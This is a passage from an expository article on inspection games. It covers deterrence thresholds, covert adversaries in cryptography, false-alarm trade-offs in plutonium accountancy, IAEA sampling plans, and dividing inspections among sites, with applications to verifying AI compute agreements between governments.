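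The inspectee also has to believe the announcement. If the true rate is 0.21 but the state thinks it is 0.15, a violation looks worth 2.5 on average, and the state will violate. The same can happen if it overrates its ability to hide. A state that thinks each visit has a 50% chance of missing a violation will violate at any rate below 0.4, even if the inspector's methods always detect one. So an inspector may have good reason to demonstrate what its methods can find, provided that the demonstration doesn't also show how to defeat them. Conversely, an inspector that bluffs by announcing 0.25 and visiting at 0.1 will get full compliance until the inspectee works out the true rate.

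### The covert adversary

Cryptographers arrived at the same threshold while working on a different problem. In *secure multiparty computation*, parties who don't trust each other compute a joint result from their private data without revealing the data. For example, two companies can find out which customers they have in common without exchanging customer lists. Protocol designers traditionally assumed either a *semi-honest* opponent, who follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages, or a *malicious* one, who may do anything. Protecting against a malicious opponent requires much more computation.

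Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed an opponent between these two, the *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat but only if it can avoid detection. They think this describes many companies and governments, which cannot be trusted to be honest but also cannot risk the embarrassment of exposure. Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties will detect any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, the *deterrence factor* ε, which corresponds to *D* in an inspection game.

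The method also relies on inspection. One party prepares several encrypted versions of the computation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they are correct. The parties then use the unopened version. If one of ten versions is faulty, the cheat has a one in ten chance of escaping, because the faulty version must be the one left unopened. A second safeguard splits each piece of input into random shares. The deterrence factor ε is 1/2 with three versions and three shares, and about 0.9 with ten of each. Accepting a factor below 1 keeps the protocol's running time to a modest multiple of that of a protocol that works only against semi-honest parties.

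Aumann and Lindell had to define ε, like *D*, in terms of the chance of detecting cheating when it takes place. If an adversary cheats in only 1% of runs, the honest parties cannot detect cheating in half of all runs, because there is none in the other 99%.

They left the comparison of risk and benefit informal. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, wrote it out. If a party gets *U*<sub>h</sub> for honesty, *U*<sub>c</sub> for successful cheating and *U*<sub>f</sub> for a failed attempt, honesty pays when

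ε > (*U*<sub>c</sub> − *U*<sub>h</sub>)/(*U*<sub>c</sub> − *U*<sub>f</sub>).

Setting *U*<sub>h</sub> = 0, *U*<sub>c</sub> = *g* and *U*<sub>f</sub> = −*c* turns the right-hand side into *g*/(*g* + *c*).

Asharov and Orlandi were mainly concerned with the penalty. In the original protocols, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else, because it could have forged the evidence. A large company might not care much if a single customer knows that it cheated. They therefore designed a protocol that gives the honest party a certificate of the cheating that any outsider can check and nobody can forge. Public exposure increases *c*, so a smaller ε is enough. In the running example, raising *c* from 40 to 90 would halve the threshold to 0.1. An arms inspector who is sure of a violation but has no evidence that would convince other governments is in a similar position to a party without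 a certificate.

They also dealt with cheats who break off the protocol when they see that a check would expose them, then blame a technical fault. Their solution makes each party hand over its answers to all possible checks before it knows which one the other side has chosen. A state can similarly refuse entry when an inspection would expose a violation. If the consequences of refusing are milder than those of a detected violation, the effective penalty is lower than the one written in the treaty, and the inspector needs to inspect more often.

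Work on low-trust verification of AI computing has since borrowed the model. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes devices in a data center that would record a cryptographic fingerprint of every computing job, so that the other side could later pick some jobs at random to check. The draft assumes a government that wants to keep any evasion secret, and it cites Aumann and Lindell for the principle that such a government will not cheat if the chance and consequences of detection outweigh the gain.

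The draft also points out that the simple condition ignores malfunctions. A record may fail a check because of cheating, but a stray bit flip or a software error could also be the cause. If the government can plausibly blame a malfunction half the time and so avoid a penalty, this weakens deterrence as much as a miss probability of 0.5, and the required inspection rate in the example doubles to 0.4. If fewer than one in five detected violations lead to a penalty, no inspection rate in the example deters cheating. Treating every technical fault as a violation would remove this excuse, but the draft warns that false accusations would soon cause the agreement to collapse.

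## False alarms and the choice of an alarm threshold

The calculations so far assumed that an inspection could miss a violation but could not raise a false alarm about an honest inspectee. Most real measurements can lead to both errors. A more sensitive test catches more violations but also raises more false alarms, so the inspector has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm.

### Missing plutonium

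*Material unaccounted for*, or MUF, is the amount by which a plant's measured stock of plutonium falls short of its book stock. The book stock is the stock measured at the start of the period, plus what has come in since, minus what has gone out. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, describe the usual test, in which the inspector raises an alarm if MUF exceeds a threshold. MUF follows a bell curve, centred on zero if no plutonium has been diverted and on the diverted amount if some has.

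Suppose the measurement errors give MUF a standard deviation of 4.86 kilograms, and the inspector worries about a diversion of 8 kilograms, one significant quantity. Each threshold then fixes both the false-alarm probability α and the miss probability β:

| Alarm threshold | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 15.0 kg | 0.1% | 93% |
| 11.3 kg | 1% | 75% |
| 8.0 kg | 5% | 50% |
| 6.2 kg | 10% | 36% |
| 4.1 kg | 20% | 21% |
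| 0 kg | 50% | 5% |

A graph of β against α falls steeply at first and then flattens. Raising α from 0.1% to 1% lowers β by about 17 percentage points, but near the bottom of the table a similar improvement requires raising α from 20% to 50%. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that an inspector can rule out false alarms only by never raising an alarm, and can be sure of catching every violation only by always raising one. These are the two ends of the curve, where β = 1 and α = 1 respectively. A useful test has α + β below 1, because an inspector that ignored the data and tossed a coin would get exactly 1.

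Only better measurement lowers both errors at once. To get α and β down to 5% each, the plant would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kilograms. That precision is hard to reach at large plants, where a small percentage error is a lot of plutonium. Suppose a plant handles 2,000 kilograms a year and the standard deviation is 0.5% of that, or 10 kilograms. A test with α at 5% then misses an 8-kilogram diversion 80% of the time. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plants that separate plutonium or make fuel from it.

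In an inspection game, unlike in ordinary statistics, the inspectee chooses which hypothesis is true. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, give the example of a plant manager who can save money by letting waste run into a river. The manager may decide whether to pollute after working out what the inspector's water tests are likely to detect.

### Splitting the game in two

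A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Inspection with false alarms is not zero-sum, because a false alarm hurts both sides. The honest inspectee is investigated and its reputation suffers some damage, while the inspector wastes effort and loses credibility. The inspector therefore can't find its best policy just by making the inspectee as badly off as possible.

Avenhaus and Zamir split the game into an inner and an outer part. In the inner game, the inspectee has decided to divert material and the inspector has settled on a value of α. The inspector wants the highest detection probability and the inspectee wants the lowest, so this part is zero-sum. Solving it for every α gives the lowest β that the inspector can guarantee however the inspectee diverts the material. The outer game uses these values of β to determine α and the probability of a violation. The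 gain, the penalty and the costs of false alarms affect only the outer game. The 2002 survey by Avenhaus and colleagues uses its hypothesis-testing framework to solve both material accountancy and data verification, in which the inspector checks figures that the inspectee has reported.

The inner game relies on the *Neyman–Pearson lemma* from statistics. According to the lemma, the test with the highest detection probability for a given α raises an alarm when the data are sufficiently more likely under violation than under compliance. For a single material balance, this means raising an alarm when MUF is large. The best test is sometimes less obvious. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under compliance, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 under violation. With α at 5%, a test that raises an alarm only for high readings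 detects 37% of violations. The best test detects 40% because it also raises an alarm for very low readings, which are more likely under violation.

To apply the lemma, the inspector needs to know what a violation would look like, but the inspectee decides that. Suppose the plant draws up a balance every half-year. The state can take 8 kilograms at once or spread the theft over both periods. Avenhaus and Zamir show that, with normally distributed errors, the inspector should add the balances and test only the total. If the two balances are equally precise, the state's best plan is to take half in each period.

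Suppose the standard deviation is 3 kilograms for each measurement of the stock and 2 kilograms for the flows in each half-year. With an overall α of 5%, an inspector who tests the two balances separately catches an evenly split diversion about a quarter of the time. Testing the total catches it 47% of the time. The total works better because the mid-year stock is both the closing stock of the first period and the opening stock of the second, so any error in measuring it cancels out.

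The disadvantage is that the inspector waits until the end of the year. Avenhaus and Zamir's result assumes that the time of detection doesn't matter. When they drop this assumption and also let the state abandon a diversion halfway, the inspector raises an alarm at mid-year if the first balance is high enough. If that balance is somewhat lower, the state may see that it has been unlucky with the measurement errors and decide not to take the rest of the material. They could not solve this version with a formula, so they calculated examples numerically.

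### How false alarms affect deterrence

Let *f* be what a false alarm costs a compliant inspectee. If the inspector visits with probability *p*, a violation is worth *g* − *p*(1 − β)(*g* + *c*) on average, as before. Compliance used to be worth 0 and is now worth −*p*α*f*. The inspectee therefore has no reason to violate when

*p*[(1 − β)(*g* + *c*) − α*f*] ≥ *g*.

With *g* = 10, *c* = 40 and β = 0.5, the lowest inspection rate that deters violation is 0.40 without false alarms. If α is 0.05 and *f* is 20, the bracketed term falls from 25 to 24 and the rate rises to about 0.42. With *p* = 1, the formula reduces to the condition that Avenhaus and Okada derived for an inspector that always inspects.

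In this example, false alarms themselves do little harm to deterrence. Trying too hard to avoid them does much more. If the inspector uses the plutonium test and cuts α from 5% to 1%, β rises to 0.75 and the inspector has to visit at a rate of 0.82. The next table shows the required rate for each α, with the inspector's cost per period if a visit costs it 1 and a false alarm costs it another 5:

| α | β | Lowest rate that deters | Inspector's cost |
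|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.93 | None | – |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The inspector's expected loss is lowest when α is about 9%. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, practitioners usually pick a conventional value such as 1% or 5%. Such a value could be right if false alarms are very damaging. If each one caused the inspector a loss of 50, the best α would be between 1% and 2%. However, some models assume that a false alarm hurts the inspector less than discovering a real diversion.

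Cochran reports that the IAEA's advisory group early on listed the probability of a false alarm, α, as one of four terms in the safeguards objective that needed a numerical value. Avenhaus and Krieger would prefer to derive α from the game, but they say that nobody has yet done this in practice because it requires knowing both sides' payoffs.

A very sensitive test can also destroy deterrence. If the inspector in the example can visit only at a rate of 0.27, the inspector deters cheating only when α is between about 27% and 55%. Above that range, an honest inspectee is accused so often that it might as well cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger found the same pattern in a model where the gain grows while a violation stays undetected. With a penalty of 6 and a gain of 9 per unit of time, any α above a certain minimum deterred cheating. At a gain of 12, only a middle range of α did, and at 14, no value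 did.

In Avenhaus and Zamir's outer game, the inspector always examines the data, so *p* is 1 and the inspector chooses only α. If the two sides choose at the same time, the equilibrium α is the one at which the inspectee does equally well by complying or violating. For the plutonium test and the payoffs used here, α is about 0.7% and β is about 0.80. The inspectee still violates with a probability of about 0.65%, because an inspector certain of compliance would never want to raise an alarm.

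Avenhaus shows that inspector leadership leaves the best α unchanged but leads the inspectee to comply. If the inspector loses 60 from an undetected violation and 10 from a detected one, leadership reduces the inspector's average loss due to violations and false alarms from 0.36 to 0.03 per period.

This makes the inspector's commitment harder to keep than a promise to visit. If the inspectee always complies, every alarm is false and both sides know it, yet the inspector has to keep investigating. If the inspector starts dismissing alarms because they have always been false, it is in effect using a test with α = 0 and β = 1, so the inspectee can safely cheat.

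### Sixty false alarms a year

A false alarm rate that looks small at one site produces many alarms across a large industry. Suppose an AI agreement covers 500 data centers and the inspector checks each once a month, with α at 1%. That makes 6,000 checks a year. If every data center complies, there will be about 60 false alarms a year, more than one a week.

Now suppose that one data center cheats every month and that each check misses the violation with probability 0.5. That data center will cause six genuine alarms a year on average, so only about one alarm in eleven will come from a violation. An inspector that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would usually be wrong.

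The inspector could raise its threshold until it expected only one false alarm a year. If its test errors followed a bell curve, as in the plutonium example, the chance of catching a violation in one check would then drop from 50% to about 10%.

Counting alarms at each site works better against steady cheating. Suppose the inspector accuses a data center only after three alarms in a year. A compliant data center has about a 0.02% chance of reaching three, so the inspector would wrongly accuse one of 500 compliant data centers about every ten years. The data center that cheats every month would have a 98% chance of reaching three.

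But these figures assume that faults occur independently. One software bug could cause alarms at the same data center month after month, or at hundreds of data centers on the same day. An inspectee who has read the rule could also do all the prohibited work at a data center in one month, and that data center would probably never reach three alarms.

The inspectee may also learn something useful from a false alarm. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, the inspector has a single inspection, which the plant manager can't observe unless it raises an alarm. After a false alarm, the manager knows that no inspections remain, so the manager starts polluting immediately.

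### Malfunction or evasion?

Rothenstein and Zamir assume that further investigation after an alarm will show both sides whether it was justified. Avenhaus and Zamir implicitly assume the same, since in their model an alarm reveals any real diversion. This is often reasonable at a nuclear plant, because inspectors can measure the stock again and look for the missing material. The assumption is more doubtful for AI work, where a computing job may leave only records.

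A government that cheats can blame a failed check on a malfunction. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls this the attribution problem. The draft cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating a dispute on the basis of ambiguous technical evidence.

The draft proposes that the two sides first test the system to learn which false positives are common and what causes them. Before the system goes into use, they would also agree on a series of steps, each involving more disclosure and closer investigation than the last. The procedure would have to end with a finding of either technical error or malice.

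The draft does not specify the steps, but a simple example shows why they could help. In the first step, an automatic check raises 60 false alarms a year and catches half of all violations. In the second step, technicians repeat the check on different hardware, which clears 90% of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 5% of the detected violations. In the third step, engineers from both sides examine the machines and logs, clearing 95% of the remaining false alarms and wrongly clearing 10% of the remaining violations.

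This would leave 0.3 false accusations a year and an overall detection probability of 43%. If the inspector relied on the first check alone and raised its threshold until false accusations were equally rare, it would catch only about 6% of violations, again assuming a bell curve. The later steps achieve more because they add new evidence, whereas a higher threshold only discards some of the evidence from the first check. They also let the two sides deal with most alarms quietly, which keeps *f* low.

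These gains depend on the cheat being unable to prepare for the later steps. The draft points out that an attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the verification system. A government could test its excuses in the same way, looking for a form of tampering that resembles a known fault at every step. The list of common false positives would help it choose which fault to imitate. The government could also use unreliable equipment or neglect maintenance so that real faults were frequent enough to hide evasion.

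The inspected government would also store the full records itself, while the inspector held only their cryptographic fingerprints. If the inspector asked for an incriminating record, the government could say that a disk had failed. The agreement could treat a missing record as a failed check, but then honest operators would fail checks because of real disk failures.

Some investigations will probably remain inconclusive, whatever the agreed procedure requires. Suppose the procedure correctly settles four in five cases of each kind, faults and violations, and leaves the rest open. If the two sides treat open cases as malfunctions, the detection probability in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the inspection rate needed for deterrence rises from 0.40 to 0.50. If they treat open cases as violations, there will be about 12 false accusations a year. The inspector faces the same choice between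 α and β as it did with the plutonium, but it can't use a bell curve to calculate the probabilities. It might respond to an open case by checking that data center more often, which harms an honest operator less than an accusation would.

The two sides would also need to trust each other's reasons for going to the next step. In the game, a false alarm leaves the inspector worse off. In the draft's worst case, however, the inspector is a rival government that wants to steal model weights, code and training data. If each step discloses more, such an inspector could gain from a false alarm and would have a reason to dispute innocent explanations. The draft leaves open what procedure would satisfy both sides and what its designers could learn from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

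## How many items to check at one site

The plutonium test compares a single figure, the total missing from a plant's books, with an alarm threshold. In much of the IAEA's other work, an inspector takes the operator's list of containers or fuel assemblies, picks some at random and checks each one against its entry. In *attribute sampling*, every item checked is either right or wrong. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, assume that wrong items are so plainly wrong that the inspector never raises a false alarm. The inspector then only has to choose the sample size.

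### The sampling formula

Suppose a store holds *N* items and the state has falsified *d* of them, for example by replacing the plutonium with a dummy. The inspector checks *n* different items, chosen at random. The state escapes detection only if the sample includes none of the *d* falsified items.

The first falsified item is outside the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If it is, the second is one of *N* − 1 remaining items, *n* of which are in the sample, so it is outside with probability 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1). Continuing in this way gives the exact chance of escape, which statisticians call *hypergeometric*:

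(1 − *n*/*N*) × (1 − *n*/(*N* − 1)) × … × (1 − *n*/(*N* − *d* + 1)).

The first factor is the largest, so the product is at most (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. If the inspector wants a detection probability of *D*, it can set this simpler expression equal to 1 − *D* and solve for *n*:

*n* ≈ *N*[1 − (1 − *D*)<sup>1/*d*</sup>].

The IAEA (2022) gives this formula in its safeguards glossary and rounds the result up. Because the formula slightly overstates the chance of escape, the sample is never too small. For a store of 1,000 items and a detection probability of 95%, the results are:

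| Falsified items | Checks by the IAEA formula | Checks by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 | 777 |
| 10 | 259 | 258 |
| 50 | 59 | 57 |
| 100 | 30 | 29 |

Sampling easily catches a violation spread over many items, because the inspector needs to find only one of them, but a violation confined to a single item, such as a container of plutonium or the record of one computing job, is very hard to catch this way. The 59 checks would almost certainly expose the violation if fifty items were falsified, but the chance falls to 46% for ten items and 6% for one.

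The significant quantity determines *d*. If each container holds 0.8 kilograms of plutonium, a state has to empty ten of them to get 8 kilograms. It needs only ten however large the store is, so larger stores require more checks. In a store of 10,000 containers, the inspector has to make 2,589 checks. If the state had to falsify 1% of that store instead, 296 checks would be enough. Similarly, an opinion pollster can interview about as many people in a large country as in a small one, because the pollster is estimating a share of the population.

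The formula's error is small. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to safeguards. They recommend the exact calculation where checks are expensive. The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) gives a closer approximation, which replaces the *N* at the front of the formula with *N* − (*d* − 1)/2 and gives the exact answer in every row of the table.

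The assumption that a check always gives the right answer matters more. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) separates the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance that the measurement identifies it. If a measurement has only an 80% chance of identifying a falsified item, the 259 checks in the table have about a 90% chance of detecting at least one of ten falsified items, instead of 95%.

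*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) applies the same reasoning to nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. Inspecting a random tenth of the satellites would give a 37% chance of finding at least one of five warheads. Perfect inspections would raise this to 41%. If there were only one warhead, even perfect inspections of the same sample would have just a 10% chance of finding it.

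Operators sometimes make honest mistakes when recording measurements. The IAEA's manual acknowledges this, but its planning assumes that every wrong entry hides a diversion. If one of 1,000 entries is an innocent error, a sample of 259 has a 26% chance of including it. The test would then correctly detect a wrong entry, but the inspector would still have to find out why it was wrong.

### The detection probabilities the IAEA aims for

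The IAEA aims for a 90% detection probability for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, according to *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The goal is 50% for low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium, which a state cannot use directly in a bomb, and 20% when inspectors only verify the seals on such material. Other goals apply in some special cases.

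In the store of 1,000 containers with *d* = 10, these goals require 206, 67 and 23 checks. Raising the 90% goal to 99% would require 370 checks in total. Geist also gives an example with 100 fuel assemblies of low-enriched uranium, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. A state would have to replace 15 of them to get a significant quantity, so an inspector who wants a 50% chance of detection picks five at random and tests whether they contain nuclear material. The inspector also counts all 100.

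Under the simplest deterrence condition, *D* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *c*), a detection probability of 90% deters a state if the penalty is at least a ninth of the gain. At 50% the penalty must be at least as large as the gain, and at 20% at least four times as large. The lower detection goals are easier to defend for low-enriched uranium, because a state would need months to turn it into bomb parts, which may give the inspector another chance to find the diversion.

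### A lot from a few items or a little from many

So far the state has emptied each container it falsified. It could also get 8 kilograms from the 1,000 containers by taking a tenth of the plutonium from 100 of them, or 1% from all of them. With a perfectly precise instrument, the inspector would need only 30 checks for a 95% chance of catching the theft from 100 containers, and only one check to catch the theft from all of them. But a quick radiation test is unlikely to detect that a container is 1% short.

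The IAEA's glossary distinguishes three kinds of *defect*, meaning a difference between the declared and the actual amount of material. In a *gross defect* all or most of the material is missing, in a *partial defect* a substantial fraction is missing, and in a *bias defect* only a small fraction is missing. Geist matches each kind with a method of detecting it. A test for the presence of nuclear material finds gross defects, and a measurement accurate to within about 10% finds partial ones. For bias defects, the inspector takes a small sample of the material for laboratory analysis, which is accurate to better than 1%.

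The agency saves money by combining the methods. For 200 items of low-enriched uranium with 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in each, Geist's plan for a 50% detection probability has ten measurements: six for gross defects, three for partial defects and only one for bias defects. A state that takes a little from each item has to falsify so many items that a few precise measurements are likely to hit one.

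The number of precise measurements needed depends on how much the coarse test can miss. In an example from the IAEA's 1982 manual, an inspector tips a container to feel whether its weight is roughly right, which may reveal a loss only if more than half the contents are gone. The state could then take just under half from each of about 20 plutonium containers, and the inspector would need 140 precise measurements for a 95% chance of detection. According to the manual, an inspector using a coarse instrument with a standard deviation of 5% can rely on it to find only losses above 20%. The state would have to falsify about 50 containers to stay below that limit, and 59 precise measurements would be enough.

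This is deliberately cautious, because the coarse instrument would also catch some smaller losses. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) found that better approximations of the detection probability allow fewer precise measurements while still erring on the safe side.

*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) works out what such a plan would require in practice. Its example is a pond with 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each containing 96 fuel pins and 2 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors have three instruments. Two are used from above to observe the glow that spent fuel produces in water. The third scans an assembly's gamma radiation, but the operator must first lift the assembly into the scanner.

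| Instrument | Smallest theft it detects | Time per assembly | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple viewer | All pins | 3 seconds | 74 | 172 |
| Digital camera | 30% of the pins | 1 minute | 203 | 543 |
| Gamma scanner | One pin | 7 minutes | 121 | 379 |
| Total time | | | 17 hours | 53 hours |

The state does best by staying just below an instrument's limit. It can take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which only the scanner would detect, so the scanner sample alone has to be large enough to include one of the 14. It can take 95 pins from each of five assemblies, in which case the scanner and camera samples together have to be large enough to include one of the five. Or it can take all the pins from four assemblies, which any of the 1,094 checks would detect if it were made on one of the four.

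Krieger and colleagues call the 53 hours unrealistic. The scanner accounts for 44 of them, but the inspector can't make up for fewer scans by using the simple viewer more. They considered a pond of 2,000 assemblies with 4 kilograms of plutonium each. There, 20 scans and a look at every other assembly through the viewer gave a detection probability of about 3%, because the state could leave one pin in each assembly it robbed. The camera is a better substitute. For a 90% chance of detection in that pond, the inspector needs 1,072 scans if the only other instrument is the viewer, and 560 if it is the camera.

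These plans also assume that the state does not replace the stolen pins with dummies that give a similar signal.

A state doesn't have to take the same amount from every assembly. Krieger and colleagues tested a plan designed for 50% detection against a mixed theft, in which the state takes 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of ten others. They calculated a detection probability of 91% if the inspector draws the scanner sample first and 85% if the camera sample comes first. The order should make no difference, since both samples are random. The lower figure leaves out the chance that the scanner finds one of the ten assemblies missing 30 pins, and including it raises the figure to 91%.

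They leave open whether some other mixture of theft sizes might beat equal thefts. The approximate formula suggests that it would gain little. Under that formula, each falsified assembly multiplies the chance of escape by a factor that depends only on the size of the theft, so one size carries the lowest risk per kilogram. Mixing in other sizes can help only by avoiding waste from rounding.

An inspector who judges each item separately may miss very small thefts, even with a precise instrument. Suppose an inspector measures 25 containers, and the state has taken from each an amount equal to one standard deviation of the measurement error. If the inspector raises an alarm only when a container appears at least three standard deviations short, the chance of an alarm is 44%. Adding up the 25 shortfalls works much better, because the total shortfall is 25 times the standard deviation for one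 container, while the standard deviation for the total is only 5 times that for one container. Applying the three-standard-deviation rule to the total raises the detection probability to 98% and lowers the false-alarm probability from about 3% to 0.1%.

*The effectiveness of sampling plans* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) reports that the IAEA's current plans test item by item, and examines adding a test of the total. The advantage of the added test depends on errors that differ from one measurement to the next. If the instrument reads every container slightly too high, measuring more containers with it does not remove the error.

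### Dividing the sample among strata

A plant usually holds several kinds of material, such as powder, pellets and finished fuel. Inspectors group similar items into *strata* and apply the sampling formula to each stratum. The state might try to exploit this by taking less than a significant quantity from any one stratum.

The IAEA's manual shows why spreading the diversion over several strata doesn't help the state. If the state takes half of what it needs from one stratum, it has to falsify only half as many items there, and its chance of escaping detection there rises from 5% to the square root of 5%, or 22%. But it has to take the other half from somewhere else, again with a 22% chance of escape, so its chance of escaping in both is 22% of 22%, or 5%. The same holds for any other division. In one of the manual's examples, a state takes 1,500 kilograms of uranium from five strata and has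 at least a 30% chance of escape in each, but its chance of escaping in all five is 4.4%.

The manual compares this rule with a solution by Avenhaus, who treated the choice of sample sizes as a game and later re-examined the stratified formula with Canty. To keep the state's best chance of escape as small as possible, the inspector should take from each stratum a sample of approximately

*n* = (material in the stratum / significant quantity) × ln(1/(1 − *D*)).

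The logarithm is about 3 for a detection probability of 95%, 2.3 for 90% and 0.7 for 50%. An inspector who wants 95% therefore needs about three checks for every significant quantity in the stratum, however many items the material is divided among. In the manual's main example, one stratum has 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium each and another has 47,760 items with 5 kilograms each. The two strata hold almost the same amount of uranium, so the game formula gives similar samples of 479 and 477 items. The IAEA's formula gives 470 and 475. The two methods differ more when a few items make up a significant quantity. For the store with 800 kilograms of plutonium in 1,000 containers, the game formula gives 300 checks and the IAEA's gives 259.

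The cost of a check doesn't affect this division. The state could take everything from one stratum, so each stratum needs a sample large enough to protect it on its own, even if its items are the most expensive to check.

Rounding *d* up slightly weakens the guarantee. In 1982 the manual left *d* as a fraction. For 360 containers of mixed uranium and plutonium powder, each holding 0.375 kilograms of plutonium, *d* was 21.3 and the sample for 95% detection was 48. The glossary now rounds *d* up to 22, which reduces the sample to 46. Rounding up is right for a single stratum, because a state that empties containers has to empty 22 of them to get 8 kilograms. But the smaller sample can fall short of the guarantee when the state takes material from several strata.

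Krieger and colleagues found such a case in a pond with two classes of assemblies, one with 1.5 kilograms of plutonium per assembly and the other with 3. They chose a sample for each class that would detect the theft of 8 kilograms from that class with 90% probability. A state that took 2 kilograms from the first class and 6 from the second faced only an 88.1% chance of detection. Taking all 8 kilograms from the second class would have required three assemblies, which held a kilogram more than the state needed, while taking 6 required exactly two.

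Adding seven checks in each class restored 90% for every division into whole kilograms, but a division into 4.5 and 3.5 kilograms still lowered it to 89.8%. Leaving *d* as a fraction avoids this shortfall for every division but requires about twenty more checks than the original plan.

### Items of unequal mass

The formula also assumes that all items in a stratum contain the same amount of material. Jaech and Donoho noted in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (1989) that this is generally untrue to some extent, and derived adjusted sample sizes. In *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (2017), Norman, Krieger and Burr treated each item's mass as random and assumed that the state would empty as few items as possible. The number of emptied items then varies from one stratum to another, even when the average item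 mass is the same.

A state that knows the masses will empty the heaviest items. Suppose half of the 1,000 containers hold 1.2 kilograms of plutonium and the other half 0.4, so that the average is still 0.8. The inspector plans for ten falsified containers and checks 259. If the state instead empties seven heavy ones, the detection probability falls from 95% to 88%.

The inspector can correct this by using the declared masses in the operator's records to treat the heavy and light containers as separate strata. It then needs to check 181 heavy containers and 70 light ones to restore the 95% detection probability. The total of 251 checks is eight fewer than before because the inspector checks fewer of the light containers, which a state has little reason to empty.

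## How to divide inspections among sites of unequal importance

An inspector with several sites to cover must decide how to divide its visits among them. Suppose one inspectee runs three sites and can violate at only one of them in any period. The inspectee gains 10 from an undetected violation at site A, 5 at site B and 1 at site C. It loses 10 if a violation is detected at any site.

### How many visits full deterrence takes

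The deterrence condition for a single site now has to hold at all three. The inspector therefore has to visit each site *i* with a probability of at least *g<sub>i</sub>*/[(1 − β*<sub>i</sub>*)(*g<sub>i</sub>* + *c<sub>i</sub>*)], where the gain, the penalty and the miss probability are those of that site. The average number of visits per period that deters violations everywhere is the sum of these minimum rates:

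Σ *g<sub>i</sub>*/[(1 − β*<sub>i</sub>*)(*g<sub>i</sub>* + *c<sub>i</sub>*)].

If a visit always detects a violation, the visit probabilities for A, B and C sum to 10/20 + 5/15 + 1/11, or about 0.92. This is below 1, so one team is enough. Each period the inspector draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the team to A if the number is below 0.50, to B if it is between 0.50 and 0.83, and to C if it is between 0.83 and 0.92. Otherwise the team makes no visit.

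If visits miss half of all violations, the sum doubles to 1.85 and the inspector needs two teams. One goes to A every period, and the other goes to B with probability 0.67 and to C with probability 0.18. If visits miss more than half, one visit per period could not deter a violation at A.

The inspectee violates at one site at most, but the inspector has to deter violations at every site, so the number of visits needed grows with the number of sites. This is a serious problem for undeclared activities. Suppose a state could hide a workshop in any of 200 buildings, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40. Deterrence by visits alone would take 40 visits per period, even if a visit to the right building were certain to expose the workshop. Intelligence that ruled out 190 of the buildings would reduce this to two. The gains are also less certain than at declared sites, because the inspector has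 to judge how useful each place would be to a violator.

### When there are too few visits

If the budget falls to 0.5 visits per period, still with no misses, the inspector would deter a violation at A only by spending all of it there. The inspectee would then violate at B and gain 5. If the inspector split the budget equally among the three sites, a violation at A would be worth 6.7 to the inspectee.

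The inspector does better by lowering the value of a violation at the most tempting site until it matches the value at the next one, then lowering both together. A violation at A is worth 10 − 20*p*<sub>A</sub> and one at B is worth 5 − 15*p*<sub>B</sub>. With *p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.5, both are worth about 2.86 when *p*<sub>A</sub> is about 0.36 and *p*<sub>B</sub> about 0.14. A violation at C is worth only 1 even without inspections, so a visit there would be wasted.

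| Visits per period | A | B | C | Value of the best violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0 | 2.86 |
| 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |

*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) derives this kind of solution for any number of sites. In this model, too, the inspectee can violate with certainty at no more than one site.

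In the model, 0.5 visits per period do not prevent a violation, because the inspectee still expects to gain 2.86 by violating at A or B. But the inspector rarely knows the gains exactly, and may have left out a drawback of violating, such as the expense of a secret programme. The inspectee will comply if that drawback outweighs the expected gain of 2.86. Equalising the expected gains at A and B makes the drawback needed for compliance as small as the budget allows.

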